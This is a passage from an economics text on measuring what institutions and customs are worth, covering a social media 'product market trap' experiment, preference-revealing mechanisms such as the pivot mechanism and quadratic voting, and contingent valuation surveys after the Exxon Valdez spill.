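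The 12,000 premium is a market price, and it equals the value of quiet only for a buyer who would pay at most 12,000 for it. Someone who would have paid 50,000 also pays 12,000, and people like C buy elsewhere. If the council extended the rule to every street, the premium would vanish because nobody would have to pay extra for a quiet one, though residents might value the quiet as much as before.

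National institutions are in this position from the start. Every house in a country is under the same constitution, so the constitution cannot explain why one house costs more than another. An economist could compare house prices across countries, but would then face the same problem as with the Dane who moved to Canada.

Both methods require people to buy or do something different when the institution changes, and nonuse value need not change what people buy or do. Suppose a woman's well-being is g(x) + h(q), where x is everything she buys and does, and q is the number of people who still speak her grandmother's dialect, which she does not speak herself. She chooses x to make g(x) as large as her budget allows. Since h(q) plays no part in that choice, she would live the same way whether the dialect's survival was worth nothing to her or 10,000. She might give 20 to a society that preserves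 it, but she can also leave that to others, so a small gift does not show that she values the dialect only a little.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

House buyers and movers take the institutions of each place as given. With customs, people's choices also affect those who choose differently. Suppose that the staff of an office go to the pub every Friday and settle much of the office's business there. A woman on the staff who dislikes pubs might pay to be included, because staying away would hurt her career, but she might also pay for the custom to end. An economist who saw her there every week would wrongly conclude that she benefits from the custom.

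Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a paper in the *American Economic Review*, give a precise account of such cases. Let u(1, X) be a person's well-being when she takes part and a fraction X of other people do too, and let u(0, X) be her well-being when she stays out. Set u(0, 0), her well-being if nobody takes part, to zero. Two values then need separate measurement:

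- The value to her of taking part, given that others do, is u(1, X) − u(0, X).
- The value to her of the whole arrangement is u(1, X) − u(0, 0), which is just u(1, X).

A person's gain from taking part in an arrangement and her gain from its existence differ by u(0, X), which is how she fares as an outsider. If being an outsider is bad enough, she can gain by taking part and still be worse off than if the arrangement did not exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Economists have usually ruled it out by setting u(0, X) to zero, on the assumption that a product does not affect people who don't use it. The two gains are then equal, so anyone who freely uses something must be better off for its existence.

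The same distinction matters in the debate over social media and teenagers' mental health. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, observes that published trials typically ask a person to quit while nearly all her friends stay. But critics of social media are making a claim about the effects of almost everybody joining. Mass use can affect even a teenager who never opens an account, for example if her friends exclude her or if institutions adapt to the platforms. So even if quitting alone does little for a teenager, she might have been much better off if few people had joined.

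### The TikTok and Instagram experiment

Bursztyn and colleagues measured both values for the same people. Their November 2024 manuscript describes the experiment most fully, and the policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) repeats the main figures. Some accounts give other numbers. For instance, UNSW's article *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) uses TikTok values from an earlier version, $59 and $28.

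The researchers recruited American undergraduates through College Pulse, a survey company, in the summer of 2023. The final TikTok sample had 371 users and 336 non-users, and the final Instagram sample had 235 users and 25 non-users. Another 272 students answered the same questions about map apps such as Google Maps. The students came from 365 universities, were 21 years old on average, and were mostly women.

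Each student chose repeatedly between keeping an account and leaving the platform for four weeks in return for money. The amounts changed with each answer until the researchers knew within $20 how much the student required. A computer would then draw an offer at random. If the offer was above the amount she required, a student selected for the study would receive it for leaving. Otherwise she would keep her account and receive no money. Her answer affected whether she got the offer but not how large it was, so exaggerating could only make her miss an offer she would have liked. The researchers planned to check profiles and phone records to confirm that people had left.

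After a practice round about Uber, platform users went through three steps:

1. **Leaving alone.** The student said how much she would need to leave while everyone else at her university stayed.
2. **Leaving when others may leave too.** She said how much she would need if the researchers had also offered every other participating student at her university money to leave.
3. **Everyone leaving.** She imagined that she alone would decide whether all participating students, including herself, left or stayed. The researchers would pay the others just enough to make up for leaving.

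The third step began with a choice involving no money, to show whether she wanted the platform on campus. If she preferred everyone to leave, the researchers offered her increasing or decreasing amounts to keep things as they were, to find out how much she would turn down. If she later went back to the platform, the shutdown would end for everyone. Non-users skipped the first two steps.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
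|---|---|---|
| Average payment users required to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users required when others might leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Average amount non-users would pay for everyone to leave | $65 | $39 |
| Users who preferred everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| Non-users who preferred everyone to leave | 83% | 56% |
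| Users who would rather live in a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |
| All respondents who would rather live in such a world | 57% | 58% |

The average TikTok user would thus need $55 to quit while everyone else stayed, but would pay $24 for everyone to quit. In the notation above, u(1, X) is −24 and u(1, X) − u(0, X) is 55, so u(0, X) is −79. The average user was therefore $79 worse off being off TikTok while the rest of the campus used it than being on a campus without TikTok. The same calculation for Instagram gives $53.

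The result for Instagram is weaker than the averages suggest. The median Instagram user valued the platform's presence on campus at plus $10, and the average is negative because the users who disliked it felt more strongly. The median for TikTok was minus $10.

The second step shows that the trap would be hard to escape. Even when other students might leave, users still required almost $40 to leave too. The four speakers of the dying language only needed to be confident that the others would come, but these students would not leave just because they expected others to. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that the situation may be a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the one in which A and B both decline to pay for the warden. If so, helping students to coordinate would not be enough, and they would also need a way to hold everyone to an agreement to leave.

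The researchers also asked users who preferred a world without the platform why they still used it. On Instagram, 76% mentioned a fear of missing out. On TikTok, 40% did, but 33% mentioned addiction and 31% entertainment, so this fear is probably only part of the explanation there.

### How far to trust the figures

The shutdown in the third step never took place, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up and College Pulse's panel covered only about 7% of undergraduates at the universities in the sample. The authors acknowledge that their wording "may come close to the boundary of deception". In the second round, which covered Instagram and maps, participants put the chance of a shutdown at about 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely were no keener on the platforms than the others. Still, the $24 and $6 are closer to survey answers than the $55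 and $47 are.

The sample is also self-selected. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the survey agreed to take part in a study that might require them to leave the platform. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% would rather have lived in a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%, short of a majority.

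Another objection is that the scales might have exaggerated the gap, because students could give negative values for the platform in the third step but not in the first. To allow for this, the researchers assumed that everyone willing to leave alone without payment would have paid $210 to leave. The average payment required to leave alone was still positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

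The comparison with map apps tests whether students simply dislike technology companies or phones. Students valued the apps less when asked about everyone giving them up, but their average valuation stayed well above zero, and Bursztyn and colleagues report that only 5% preferred a world without map apps.

The two ways of counting trapped users also give conflicting results, which is a harder problem to resolve. A four-week shutdown on campus was wanted by 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users, but a world without the platform was wanted by 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users. Students who gave one answer tended to give the other, so the questions are related, but losing TikTok on one campus for four weeks is very different from its permanent disappearance. The experiment gives good reason to think that many users would prefer these platforms gone, but much less reason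 to trust any exact percentage.

Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) also found that people want a good deal of money to leave a social media platform while others stay. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, they studied 19,923 American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X, who required an average of $78 to $101 to give up a platform for a month. They estimate that each platform is worth $53 billion to $215 billion a year to its American users. These totals add up what users would need to be paid to leave one at a time, so they are a poor guide to how much users would lose from a national ban, which would also remove the disadvantage of being the only one without an account.

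The third step has had no comparable test. *Adolescent Social Media Use and Welfare* (List, Samek and Song, 2025) comes closest. It is a registered plan to ask between 1,200 and 1,500 adolescents about giving up social media together with their class or their whole school. The registry entry, last updated in November 2025, contains no results. Bursztyn and colleagues found similar attitudes to other products in a survey of 500 Americans, though with no money at stake. Of those who owned a luxury brand, 44% would have preferred a world without it, and 91% of iPhone owners wanted Apple to release a new model every two years instead of every year.

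### Use without wanting, and wanting without use

A social media platform is more like a custom than a legal order because individuals can leave it. A student can delete her account and accept the consequences, just as an employee can stop going to the pub with colleagues. A citizen cannot give up her country's contract law while everyone else keeps it, except by emigrating, so economists often have no individual choice to observe. The customs that people can leave individually are also the ones where leaving is most likely to lead to exclusion.

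Wide use of an institution therefore does not show that people want it, and knowing that they joined because others had does not settle the question. In *Reflecting on 1,000 Social Media Journeys* (2026), a study of 3,533 reasons for moving between platforms, one in five moves was due to the new platform's popularity. People would give that reason both for joining a platform that does no harm to outsiders, like a telephone network, and for joining one only to avoid being left out. To distinguish these cases, an economist has to find out how outsiders fare, or ask users to compare the present with a world in which nobody uses the platform.

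Low use is just as ambiguous. Most tenants never take their landlord to court, but many get their repairs done because the landlord knows they could. A court that hears few such cases may therefore be working well. People may also hide their support for something they want. In a model in *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026), some people post a more popular opinion than their own. Their real opinion then goes unseen, and they end up worse off than if everyone had posted honestly. The hall where the four speakers of the dying language would meet may be empty only because each expects the others to stay home.

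## Rules that make honest reports pay

People's choices reveal little about what an institution is worth to them, so a group may have to ask its members and decide from their answers. When the residents' association did this in the quiet-Sunday example, A, B and C could each gain by lying. Economists have designed rules that remove or reduce this gain. These rules are meant for decisions that bind everyone, so nobody can refuse a charge or carry on as before. Separate impossibility results apply to contracts that people are free to turn down.

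### The pivot mechanism

In 1971 Edward Clarke described a tax that gives people a reason to report honestly what a public good is worth to them. Theodore Groves independently developed a similar procedure, and William Vickrey had applied the idea to private goods in 1961. Economists therefore call the family Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanisms. In *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (1976), Tideman and Tullock explained Clarke's version, now known as the pivot mechanism, and recommended it for public decisions.

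The association first divides the warden's cost of 90 into equal shares of 30, which don't depend on what anyone reports. The rule is then worth 80 − 30 = 50 to A, 70 − 30 = 40 to B and −40 − 30 = −70 to C. Each resident reports this net value, and the association adopts the rule if the reports sum to more than zero. Honest reports sum to 20, so it adopts the rule. It then works out what it would have decided leaving out each resident's report in turn. A resident whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to the net loss that the change causes the other two.

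| | Net value | Sum of the other two reports | Decision without this resident | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 − 70 = −30 | No rule | 30 |
| B | 40 | 50 − 70 = −20 | No rule | 20 |
| C | −70 | 50 + 40 = 90 | Rule | 0 |

A and B pay these taxes on top of their cost shares, so each ends up 20 better off than with no rule.

To see why each resident does best by reporting honestly, let v be a resident's true net value and S the sum of the other residents' reports, which the resident cannot change.

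- If S is negative, the resident can have no rule for nothing, or have the rule by paying a tax of −S. The rule is worth the tax if v is greater than −S, which is the same as v + S > 0.
- If S is positive, the resident can have the rule without paying any tax, or block it by paying a tax of S. Blocking is worth the tax only if the rule would cost the resident more than S, which is the same as v + S < 0.

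In both cases the resident wants the rule when v + S is positive and not when it is negative. An honest report produces that decision. Because the size of the tax depends only on the other reports, a lie either changes nothing for the resident or leads to a decision that is worse for them.

For example, if A reports 25 instead of 50, the sum falls to −5, the rule fails, and A misses a gain of 20 after tax. If C claims a loss of 100 instead of 70, C blocks the rule but pays a tax of 90 to avoid a loss of 70. Each person does best by reporting honestly, even if the others lie. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy, and they call a decision rule strategy-proof if honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone.

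The proof does not show that people will bother to work out their values. In a large electorate hardly anybody changes the result, so, as Tideman and Tullock admit, people have almost no incentive to vote.

### The costs of the tax

The rule creates a surplus of 20, but the association collects 50 in tax. If the association destroyed this money, the three residents would together be 30 worse off than with no rule. A simple majority vote would have produced the same decision, by two to one, without any tax.

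The association also cannot simply return the money to the residents, because they could then gain by misreporting. Suppose it returns a third of the revenue to each resident. If A reports 31 instead of 50, the rule still passes and A still pays 30, but B's tax rises from 20 to 39, so A's rebate rises from about 17 to 23. If B also reports 31, the reports sum to −8 and the association rejects the rule. Tideman and Tullock suggest wasting the money, giving it to people who have no vote, or having pairs of communities exchange their revenues.

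This problem shrinks as the group grows. Green, Kohlberg and Laffont (1976), in *Partial Equilibrium Approach to the Free-Rider Problem*, found that with equal rebates, people's best reports get closer to the truth in large groups. Tideman and Tullock estimated that the taxes from a vote on the whole US federal budget would total about $2,000, or a thousandth of a penny per person. The waste is therefore only a minor objection in a country, though it is a serious one on a street of three people.

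C's loss of 70 doesn't shrink in the same way, and promising to compensate C for whatever loss C reports would again tempt C to exaggerate. Tideman and Tullock imagine neighbours voting to turn one man's house into a park. They would handle such cases with constitutional limits, such as allowing the proposal only if it includes reasonable compensation. Opponents can also pay a lot when they win. If C's net loss were 100, C would block the rule and pay 90, although the street would get no quiet and hire no warden. In *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem*, Fryxell objects that nobody should pay if nothing is produced, and proposes a modified version for large populations that meets this requirement.

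Better cost shares would solve several of these problems. If the association charged A and B 65 each and paid C 40, their net values would be 15, 5 and 0. No single report would change the decision, and nobody would pay a tax or lose from the rule. But, as with Lindahl's charges, the association would already have to know roughly what quiet is worth to each resident. Tideman and Tullock would have the shares set by an official whose pay falls as the taxes rise. The official could not use people's earlier reports, because people would then misreport to lower their future shares.

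Two people can also exploit the mechanism very easily by working together. Suppose A and B each overstate their value by 100, so that they report 150 and 140. Without A's report the sum would be 140 − 70 = 70, and without B's it would be 150 − 70 = 80. Both sums are positive, so neither report changes the decision and neither resident pays a tax. A gains 50 and B gains 40, instead of 20 each. The same lies would get the rule passed even if C's net loss were 120, when the street ought to reject it. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, points out that one person who can pretend to be two can do this alone.

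Experimental results are mixed. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) reports that Vernon Smith found in 1980 that variants of the mechanism worked in the laboratory. But Weyl calls the results of later experiments by Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac, published in 2000, "disastrous". People facing an unfamiliar tax can fail to see that honest reporting is in their interest, even when this has been proved.

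### Two impossibility theorems

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, shows that a group usually can't avoid the tax by choosing a better voting rule. Suppose a group uses only its members' rankings to choose among at least three options, any of which could win, and members may have any ranking. Then either someone can sometimes gain by misreporting, or one member is a dictator whose favourite always wins. The theorem is closely related to Arrow's theorem on combining rankings.

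For example, suppose seven households vote on whether Sundays should be quiet all day, only in the morning, or not at all. Three vote for the whole day, three for no rule and one for the morning, and ties go to the whole day. The household that wants quiet mornings prefers no rule to a whole quiet day, so it gains by voting for no rule instead.

A different voting rule might prevent this lie, but it would let voters gain from another. If no voter can ever gain by lying, the winning option must still win after a voter changes their ranking without moving any option from below the winner to above it. Otherwise a voter with one of the two rankings would gain by reporting the other. The households' vote fails this test because the whole day stops winning when the last household swaps its top two options, even though that household ranks the whole day last both times. When at least three options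 could each win and voters can rank the options in any order, only a dictatorship always passes the test.

The theorem does not apply to a choice between two options, where nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. It also does not apply if people's preferences follow a simple enough pattern. Suppose the residents must choose the number of quiet hours, and each likes an option less the further it is from their ideal. If they adopt the middle of the three ideals, nobody can gain by lying. A resident whose ideal is below the middle one could change the result only by reporting a number above the middle one, which would move the result further from their ideal.

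This rule gives people no reason to misreport their preferences, but its outcome can be inefficient. In the earlier example an hour of quiet cost 9, so with equal shares of 3 an hour A and B would want all 24 hours and C would want none. The rule picks the middle preference, 24 hours, although the efficient length is ten. A whole day of quiet would leave the group about 19 worse off than no quiet, because the rule doesn't account for how strongly C objects.

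The pivot mechanism avoids the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem by adding payments. An outcome includes what each person pays, and everybody prefers to pay less, so not every ranking of outcomes is possible. But Laffont and Green (1977) proved in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* that if honesty is a dominant strategy and the decision is always efficient, the payments must have the form that Groves described. Each person receives the sum of the others' reported gains from the decision, minus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2013) note in *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* that such payments generally do not balance. No rule can therefore guarantee honesty, efficiency and a balanced budget together.

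A case with two neighbours shows why. Each may value a proposal at any amount, but the values 10 and −20 are enough here. Let x₊ and x₋ be the amounts subtracted from the first neighbour's payment when the second reports 10 and −20, respectively. Let y₊ and y₋ be the amounts subtracted from the second neighbour's payment when the first reports 10 and −20.

| First reports | Second reports | Efficient decision | Condition for a balanced budget |
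|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Adopt | x₊ + y₊ = 20 |
| 10 | −20 | Reject | x₋ + y₊ = 0 |
| −20 | 10 | Reject | x₊ + y₋ = 0 |
| −20 | −20 | Reject | x₋ + y₋ = 0 |

In the top row each neighbour receives the other's gain of 10, so the subtractions must add up to 20. Adding the top and bottom conditions gives x₊ + x₋ + y₊ + y₋ = 20, while adding the two middle conditions gives x₊ + x₋ + y₊ + y₋ = 0. No amounts can satisfy both equations, so the budget fails to balance in at least one of the four cases.

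### Asking for less than honesty whatever others do

A group can still have both an efficient decision and a balanced budget if it accepts a weaker guarantee about people's behaviour. Groves and John Ledyard published such a mechanism in 1977. Each resident says how many hours to add to or subtract from the total, instead of reporting a value, and the street gets the sum.

In one version for three people, each resident pays 3 per hour of quiet, plus a third of the square of the gap between their own request and the average of the other two. Each also receives a quarter of the square of the difference between the other two requests. Using the earlier values for an hour of quiet, A asks for 7⅓ hours, B asks for 6⅓ and C asks to remove 3⅔. These requests add up to the efficient ten hours, and nobody can gain by changing only their own. A pays 17, B pays 6.50 and C pays 66.50, for a total of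 exactly 90.

Nothing is wasted, but C is 106.50 worse off than with no rule, a bigger loss than under the pivot mechanism. Buterin and colleagues note that the Groves-Ledyard mechanism can leave people worse off than if they had not taken part. A's best request also depends on what B and C ask for, so to arrive at these requests, the residents need to know each other's preferences or keep adjusting their requests until nobody wants to change.

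In a mechanism that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet proposed in 1979, each person's payment depends on the average effect their report would have on others, rather than its actual effect. Suppose each of the two neighbours is equally likely to value the proposal at 10 or −20. A neighbour who reports 10 receives 5, because the other has a one-half chance of also supporting the proposal and gaining 10. A neighbour who reports −20 receives nothing. Each neighbour pays the other's reward, so the budget always balances.

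Honesty is best here as long as the other neighbour is honest. Somebody who dislikes the proposal but pretends to support it gains 5 and has a one-half chance of losing 20, so she loses 5 on average. But if she believes that the other neighbour has only a one-in-ten chance of supporting the proposal, her expected loss from it is only 2, and lying gains her 3 on average. The mechanism therefore works only if the organiser knows how likely each value is and everyone agrees on those probabilities. That assumption might be reasonable for a decision that a town makes every year, but hardly for a new dispute over a custom.

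### Quadratic voting

In quadratic voting, people buy votes for or against a proposal and pay the square of the number they buy. One vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. If an extra vote raises a side's chance of winning by p, then someone with a net value of n gains pn from each vote. The cost of a little more voting is 2x for someone who already has x votes, so the best number to buy is

x = pn / 2.

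Suppose each resident thinks an extra vote changes the rule's chance of passing by 0.1. A buys 2.5 votes for the rule and B buys 2, while C buys 3.5 against it. The rule wins by one vote. A pays 6.25, B pays 4 and C pays 12.25. In the version Weyl analyses, each person's payment is split equally among the other voters, so the budget balances.

Everyone buys votes in proportion to the net value they place on the outcome, so the side with more at stake wins. This result depends on the price being the square of the number of votes. If people paid the cube instead, the number of votes they bought would rise only with the square root of that value, and strong preferences would count for too little.

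The calculation assumes that everyone has the same p, which is unlikely on a street of three people. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) shows that it is not exactly true in a large group either. The paper assumes that people's values are drawn independently from a range everyone knows, and that each person knows only their own value. If supporters have more at stake on average, most people buy votes roughly in proportion to their values, but an extreme opponent may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to reverse the result alone. The paper proves that the chance that such a person is present falls towards zero as the group grows, so the inefficiency does too.

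Real voters are also unsure which side has more at stake. Supporters of the side expected to lose tend to think a close result is more likely, so they buy too many votes. Weyl, who proposed quadratic voting, calculated a loss of at most 5% of the possible benefit in the examples he tried. In an example based on California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage, the loss was 4%, against 47% for ordinary majority voting. Majority voting did better when preferences were symmetrical. Weyl approximated these results and did not prove them.

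If people pay for votes with money, rich people can buy more of them. *Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) describes a version in which voters use "voice credits" instead. Each voter gets the same budget of credits to spend across several issues, so a resident who spends more on quiet Sundays has less to spend on parking. The votes then show how much the resident cares about quiet compared with parking, but somebody who cares desperately about both would vote the same way as somebody who cares slightly about both.

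### Quadratic funding

Buterin and colleagues extended the idea to projects that people can propose and pay for themselves. In quadratic funding, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

F = (Σ√cᵢ)².

If nine people give 1 each, the project receives 9² = 81, of which 72 is a subsidy. If one person gives 9, the project receives 9 and no subsidy. A small contribution therefore attracts a large subsidy when many others support the same project.

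To see why this can be efficient, let Vᵢ(F) be the value of the project to person i when its funding is F. Each person chooses a contribution to make Vᵢ(F) − cᵢ as large as possible, which leads to

V′ᵢ(F) = √cᵢ / Σ√cⱼ.

The left side is the value to person i of one more unit of funding. The right sides add up to 1 across contributors, so their marginal values also add up to 1, the cost of one more unit, as Samuelson's condition requires.

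Buterin and colleagues also consider letting people contribute against a project, with the square roots of those contributions subtracted from the sum. On the quiet street, A would then give about 54 and B would give 40, while C would pay about 18 to reduce the funding. The formula gives 90, which pays for the efficient ten hours. The contributions exceed the cost by 22, so the fund needs no subsidy. But C ends up about 58 worse off, losing 40 from the quiet and spending 18 to oppose it.

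The result requires that people act alone, that more funding brings diminishing benefits, and that the value of one project doesn't depend on another. Contributors must also ignore the cost of the subsidy. Buterin and colleagues estimate that if contributors consider the taxes that pay for it, funding stops when another dollar would still bring the group about two dollars of value. A philanthropist with a limited budget can scale the subsidy down, but a fund that pays only a tenth of it would leave projects much further below the efficient level.

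### Collusion and false identities

Under quadratic voting, one person pays 100 for ten votes, but two people who buy five each pay only 50 in total. People can therefore gain by spreading votes over several names. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, a 2025 study of a programme that rewards blockchain projects, describes a similar gain without false identities. Two voters who support different projects can each give half of their tokens to the other's project, which raises each project's support by about 41% (a factor of √2).

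Under quadratic funding, a person with several identities can gain extra funding without a partner. If they give 1 to a project under each of two names, they pay 2 and the project receives 4. Buterin and colleagues calculate that even if a fund pays only a tenth of the formula's amount, someone posing as 20 people can double their money. They conclude that quadratic funding cannot work without reliable identity checks, but note that false identities would also wreck an ordinary election.

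Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, studied what happens without such checks. They used records of ten recent votes from each of five online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens and can open as many accounts as they like. They calculated that splitting one holding over many accounts would multiply its quadratic voting power by between 1,172 and 4,039. In one organisation, an attacker could win a vote on $300 million by spending about $75,000. These figures come from calculations, not observed attacks. Charging fees to open accounts would not solve the problem, because an attacker's power would still grow in proportion to wealth. *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024) reports that Gitcoin, a grants programme that uses the quadratic rule, asks users to link social media accounts and pay some tokens.

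Identity checks do not stop real people from colluding. Weyl estimates that three to seven people with extreme views could distort a quadratic vote across California if nobody expected them to collude. He calls this "hardly better" than the pivot mechanism, which two people can exploit. If other voters knew that such a group might exist, they would buy more votes, and the group would need roughly a thousand members to do much harm.

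Colluders may also cheat each other. Buterin and colleagues describe a group of 100 people who each give $1,000 to a sham project, receive $1 million from a fund that pays a tenth of the formula's amount, and share it equally. Each makes a profit of $9,000. But a member who secretly gives nothing saves $1,000 while their share falls by only $199, so everyone has a reason to cheat. Collusion between projects that back each other may be harder to break up. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) shows that in a large enough group the arrangement stays profitable for those who keep to it even if some members do not. Project owners can also punish defectors in later rounds.

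### A test with California voters

Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tested a simplified form of quadratic voting on four proposals for California's 2016 ballot, which concerned bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants, teachers' tenure and public votes on large bonds. The researchers recruited 647 Californians online and asked how they would vote. Each person also divided 100 points among the proposals to show how much each one mattered to them.

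About half the participants then used quadratic voting. They could cast one vote of weight 1 on every proposal, three votes of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5, or a single vote of weight 2, so they had less total weight if they voted on fewer proposals. The researchers promised $250 to an organisation supporting any proposal that passed. The other half used storable votes, a simpler method in which each person got one extra vote to use on any proposal.

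Neither method changed the result on any of the four proposals. The immigration proposal came closest, failing by 136 to 130 under majority voting and by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting. Casella and Sanchez therefore drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each half of the sample to see what might happen in similar groups. They measured benefit on a scale where 0% is the expected result of choosing at random and 100% means every proposal goes to the side with more points.

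| Quadratic voting sample, average over four models of voter behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
| Simulations in which a minority won at least one proposal | 30% |
| Share of possible benefit under quadratic voting | 98% |
| Share of possible benefit under majority voting | 94% |
| Simulations with a minority win that reduced total benefit | 31% |

The difference between 98% and 94% was not statistically significant. It also depends on participants' stated priorities, since the points carried no reward. Of the participants, 40% chose the single heaviest vote, but only 24% would have if they had followed the theory's recommendations. The study gives modest support to the idea that intense minorities can win without much harm to everyone else, but it does not show that quadratic voting improves real decisions.

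Storable votes may work even if people don't follow the theory exactly. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey) found that groups in laboratory experiments came very close to the predicted efficiency even though individuals did not use the best strategies, apparently because they still spent more votes on what mattered more to them.

### Choosing a norm instead of a project

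Many of these results apply to norms as well as to projects. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, for example, covers a choice among three religious holidays as well as a choice among three bridges. A norm that needs no budget can even reduce the taxes people pay under the pivot mechanism. If the street keeps its Sundays quiet by custom, without a warden, the values are 80, 70 and −40. No single report changes the decision, so nobody pays a tax, although C still loses 40.

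But the association cannot rely on a vote to produce quiet. It can hire a warden after a vote, whereas a custom exists only if people follow it. C could lose the vote and keep repairing motorcycles. The custom's value to A and B would then depend on how many others ignored it, which A and B might not know when they made their reports.

The proof for the pivot mechanism assumes that each person knows their own value without learning it from the others. That is reasonable for a warden whose hours are fixed in advance, but it fails for the four speakers of the dying language, because a speaker who hears that the others value the meeting highly will expect them to come and will value it more. Asking about a complete outcome reduces this problem, as it did for the weekly meeting, but somebody still has to make that outcome happen.

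Quadratic funding is even less suited to norms, because money cannot produce a custom the way it produces a park, though it could pay for a campaign, a language school or a festival. But where people disagree about what their society should be, contributions against a project may let some people silence others. Buterin and colleagues accept that this could threaten free speech, although they also see such contributions as a way to deter fraud.

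The mechanisms also differ in what they reveal about how much people want a norm. Honest reports to the pivot mechanism state people's values in money, so an economist can add them up. Quadratic votes show at best how large people's values are relative to each other's, and Groves-Ledyard requests are not values.

Collusion is hard to define in disputes over norms, which often involve churches, parties and unions. In an online discussion, *Quadratic voting and collusion*, one participant compares colluding voters to the Teamsters union joining a coalition with the civil rights movement, and asks how anyone could tell collusion from solidarity. Another replies that collusion means spreading votes over several people to avoid the quadratic cost. This definition separates the two in principle, but an official who sees a thousand church members each buy one vote cannot tell whether they all care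 about the issue or are helping a few who do.

A group could instead insist on a rule that no coalition can exploit. In *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms*, Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2016) prove that if such a rule must also keep people honest whatever they believe about each other, it can depend only on the share of people who favour each option. On the quiet street, the association would count two residents in favour and one against, and reach the same decision whether C stood to lose 70 or 7,000.

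## The dispute over stated willingness to pay

To estimate what an unspoilt coastline is worth to a hundred million households, a government could interview a sample of them, whereas it could not run the pivot mechanism on them all. Contingent valuation is a survey method in which researchers describe a public good and ask people what they would pay for it, or how they would vote on providing it at a given cost. It is called "contingent" because the answers depend on the description.

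Economists had used willingness-to-pay surveys for more than twenty years before much money depended on the results. In 1989, an oil spill in Alaska killed wildlife that most Americans would never have seen. The public's loss could add billions of dollars to what the polluter owed, but it was a loss of nonuse value, so nobody could infer it from what people bought. The two sides in the legal claim paid for much of the research that followed, and economists still disagree about whether the survey answers measure value at all.

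### From votes to an amount of money

In a typical survey, an interviewer describes the good as it is now, a programme that would change it, and a tax or other compulsory payment that would fund the programme. The respondent then votes for or against the programme at a stated cost. The researchers vary the cost at random, so the groups who see different costs are otherwise alike.

Suppose that a town of 10,000 households is considering a quiet-Sunday rule, and interviewers ask a sample to vote on it.

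| One-off tax per household | Share voting yes |
|---|---|
| 20 | 70% |
| 60 | 50% |
| 100 | 30% |

Half the households would pay at least 60, so the median willingness to pay is 60. The mean is harder to find, because a vote shows only whether a household's value is above or below one figure. A cautious method gives each household the lowest value consistent with the votes. The 30% who would pay 100 count as 100, the 20% who would pay 60 but not 100 count as 60, the 20% who would pay 20 but not 60 count as 20, and the rest count as 0. The mean is then at least

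0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 46,

and the rule is worth at least 460,000 to the town. By Samuelson's condition, this total is what the town should compare with the cost of the wardens. The median is more useful for predicting a referendum, since a majority would vote for any tax below 60.

The calculation assumes that nobody would pay to avoid the rule. This is reasonable for a policy that prevents an oil spill, but for quiet Sundays it would treat C's loss of 40 as zero.

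### The Exxon Valdez survey

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound and spilled 11 million gallons of oil. The same year, a US federal court ruled that claims for damage to natural resources could include nonuse losses. The State of Alaska hired a team to measure them. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes the team's survey, which took 18 months to develop and was tested in six focus groups and four pilot surveys.

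Interviewers spent almost half of each 40-minute conversation explaining the spill and a plan to prevent another one. They said that the spill had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds but threatened no Alaskan bird species with extinction, and that scientists expected the populations to recover within three to five years. Under the plan, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for the next ten years. Oil companies would pay part of the cost, and each household would pay a one-time federal tax.

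The team usually chose the option likely to give a lower figure. Interviewers showed no pictures of oiled birds and read out reasons for voting no, and the team counted "not sure" as a no. The team also asked about willingness to pay, although willingness to accept was the correct measure in principle because the public already had a right to the unspoilt Sound. People tend to find questions about accepting money for such a loss implausible, because they do not think the Sound is theirs to sell.

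The survey reached 75.2% of eligible households, and 1,043 people took part.

| One-time tax | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| $30 | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| $60 | 51% | 44% | 6% |
| $120 | 34% | 59% | 7% |

Each respondent then voted again, at a higher cost after a yes or a lower cost after a no. The team used both votes to calculate several values for roughly 91 million English-speaking households.

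| Statistic | Per household | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Median of a fitted curve | $30 | $2.8 billion |
| Lowest mean consistent with the votes | $54 | $4.9 billion |
| Mean of a fitted curve that lets some households have a value of zero | $79 | $7.2 billion |

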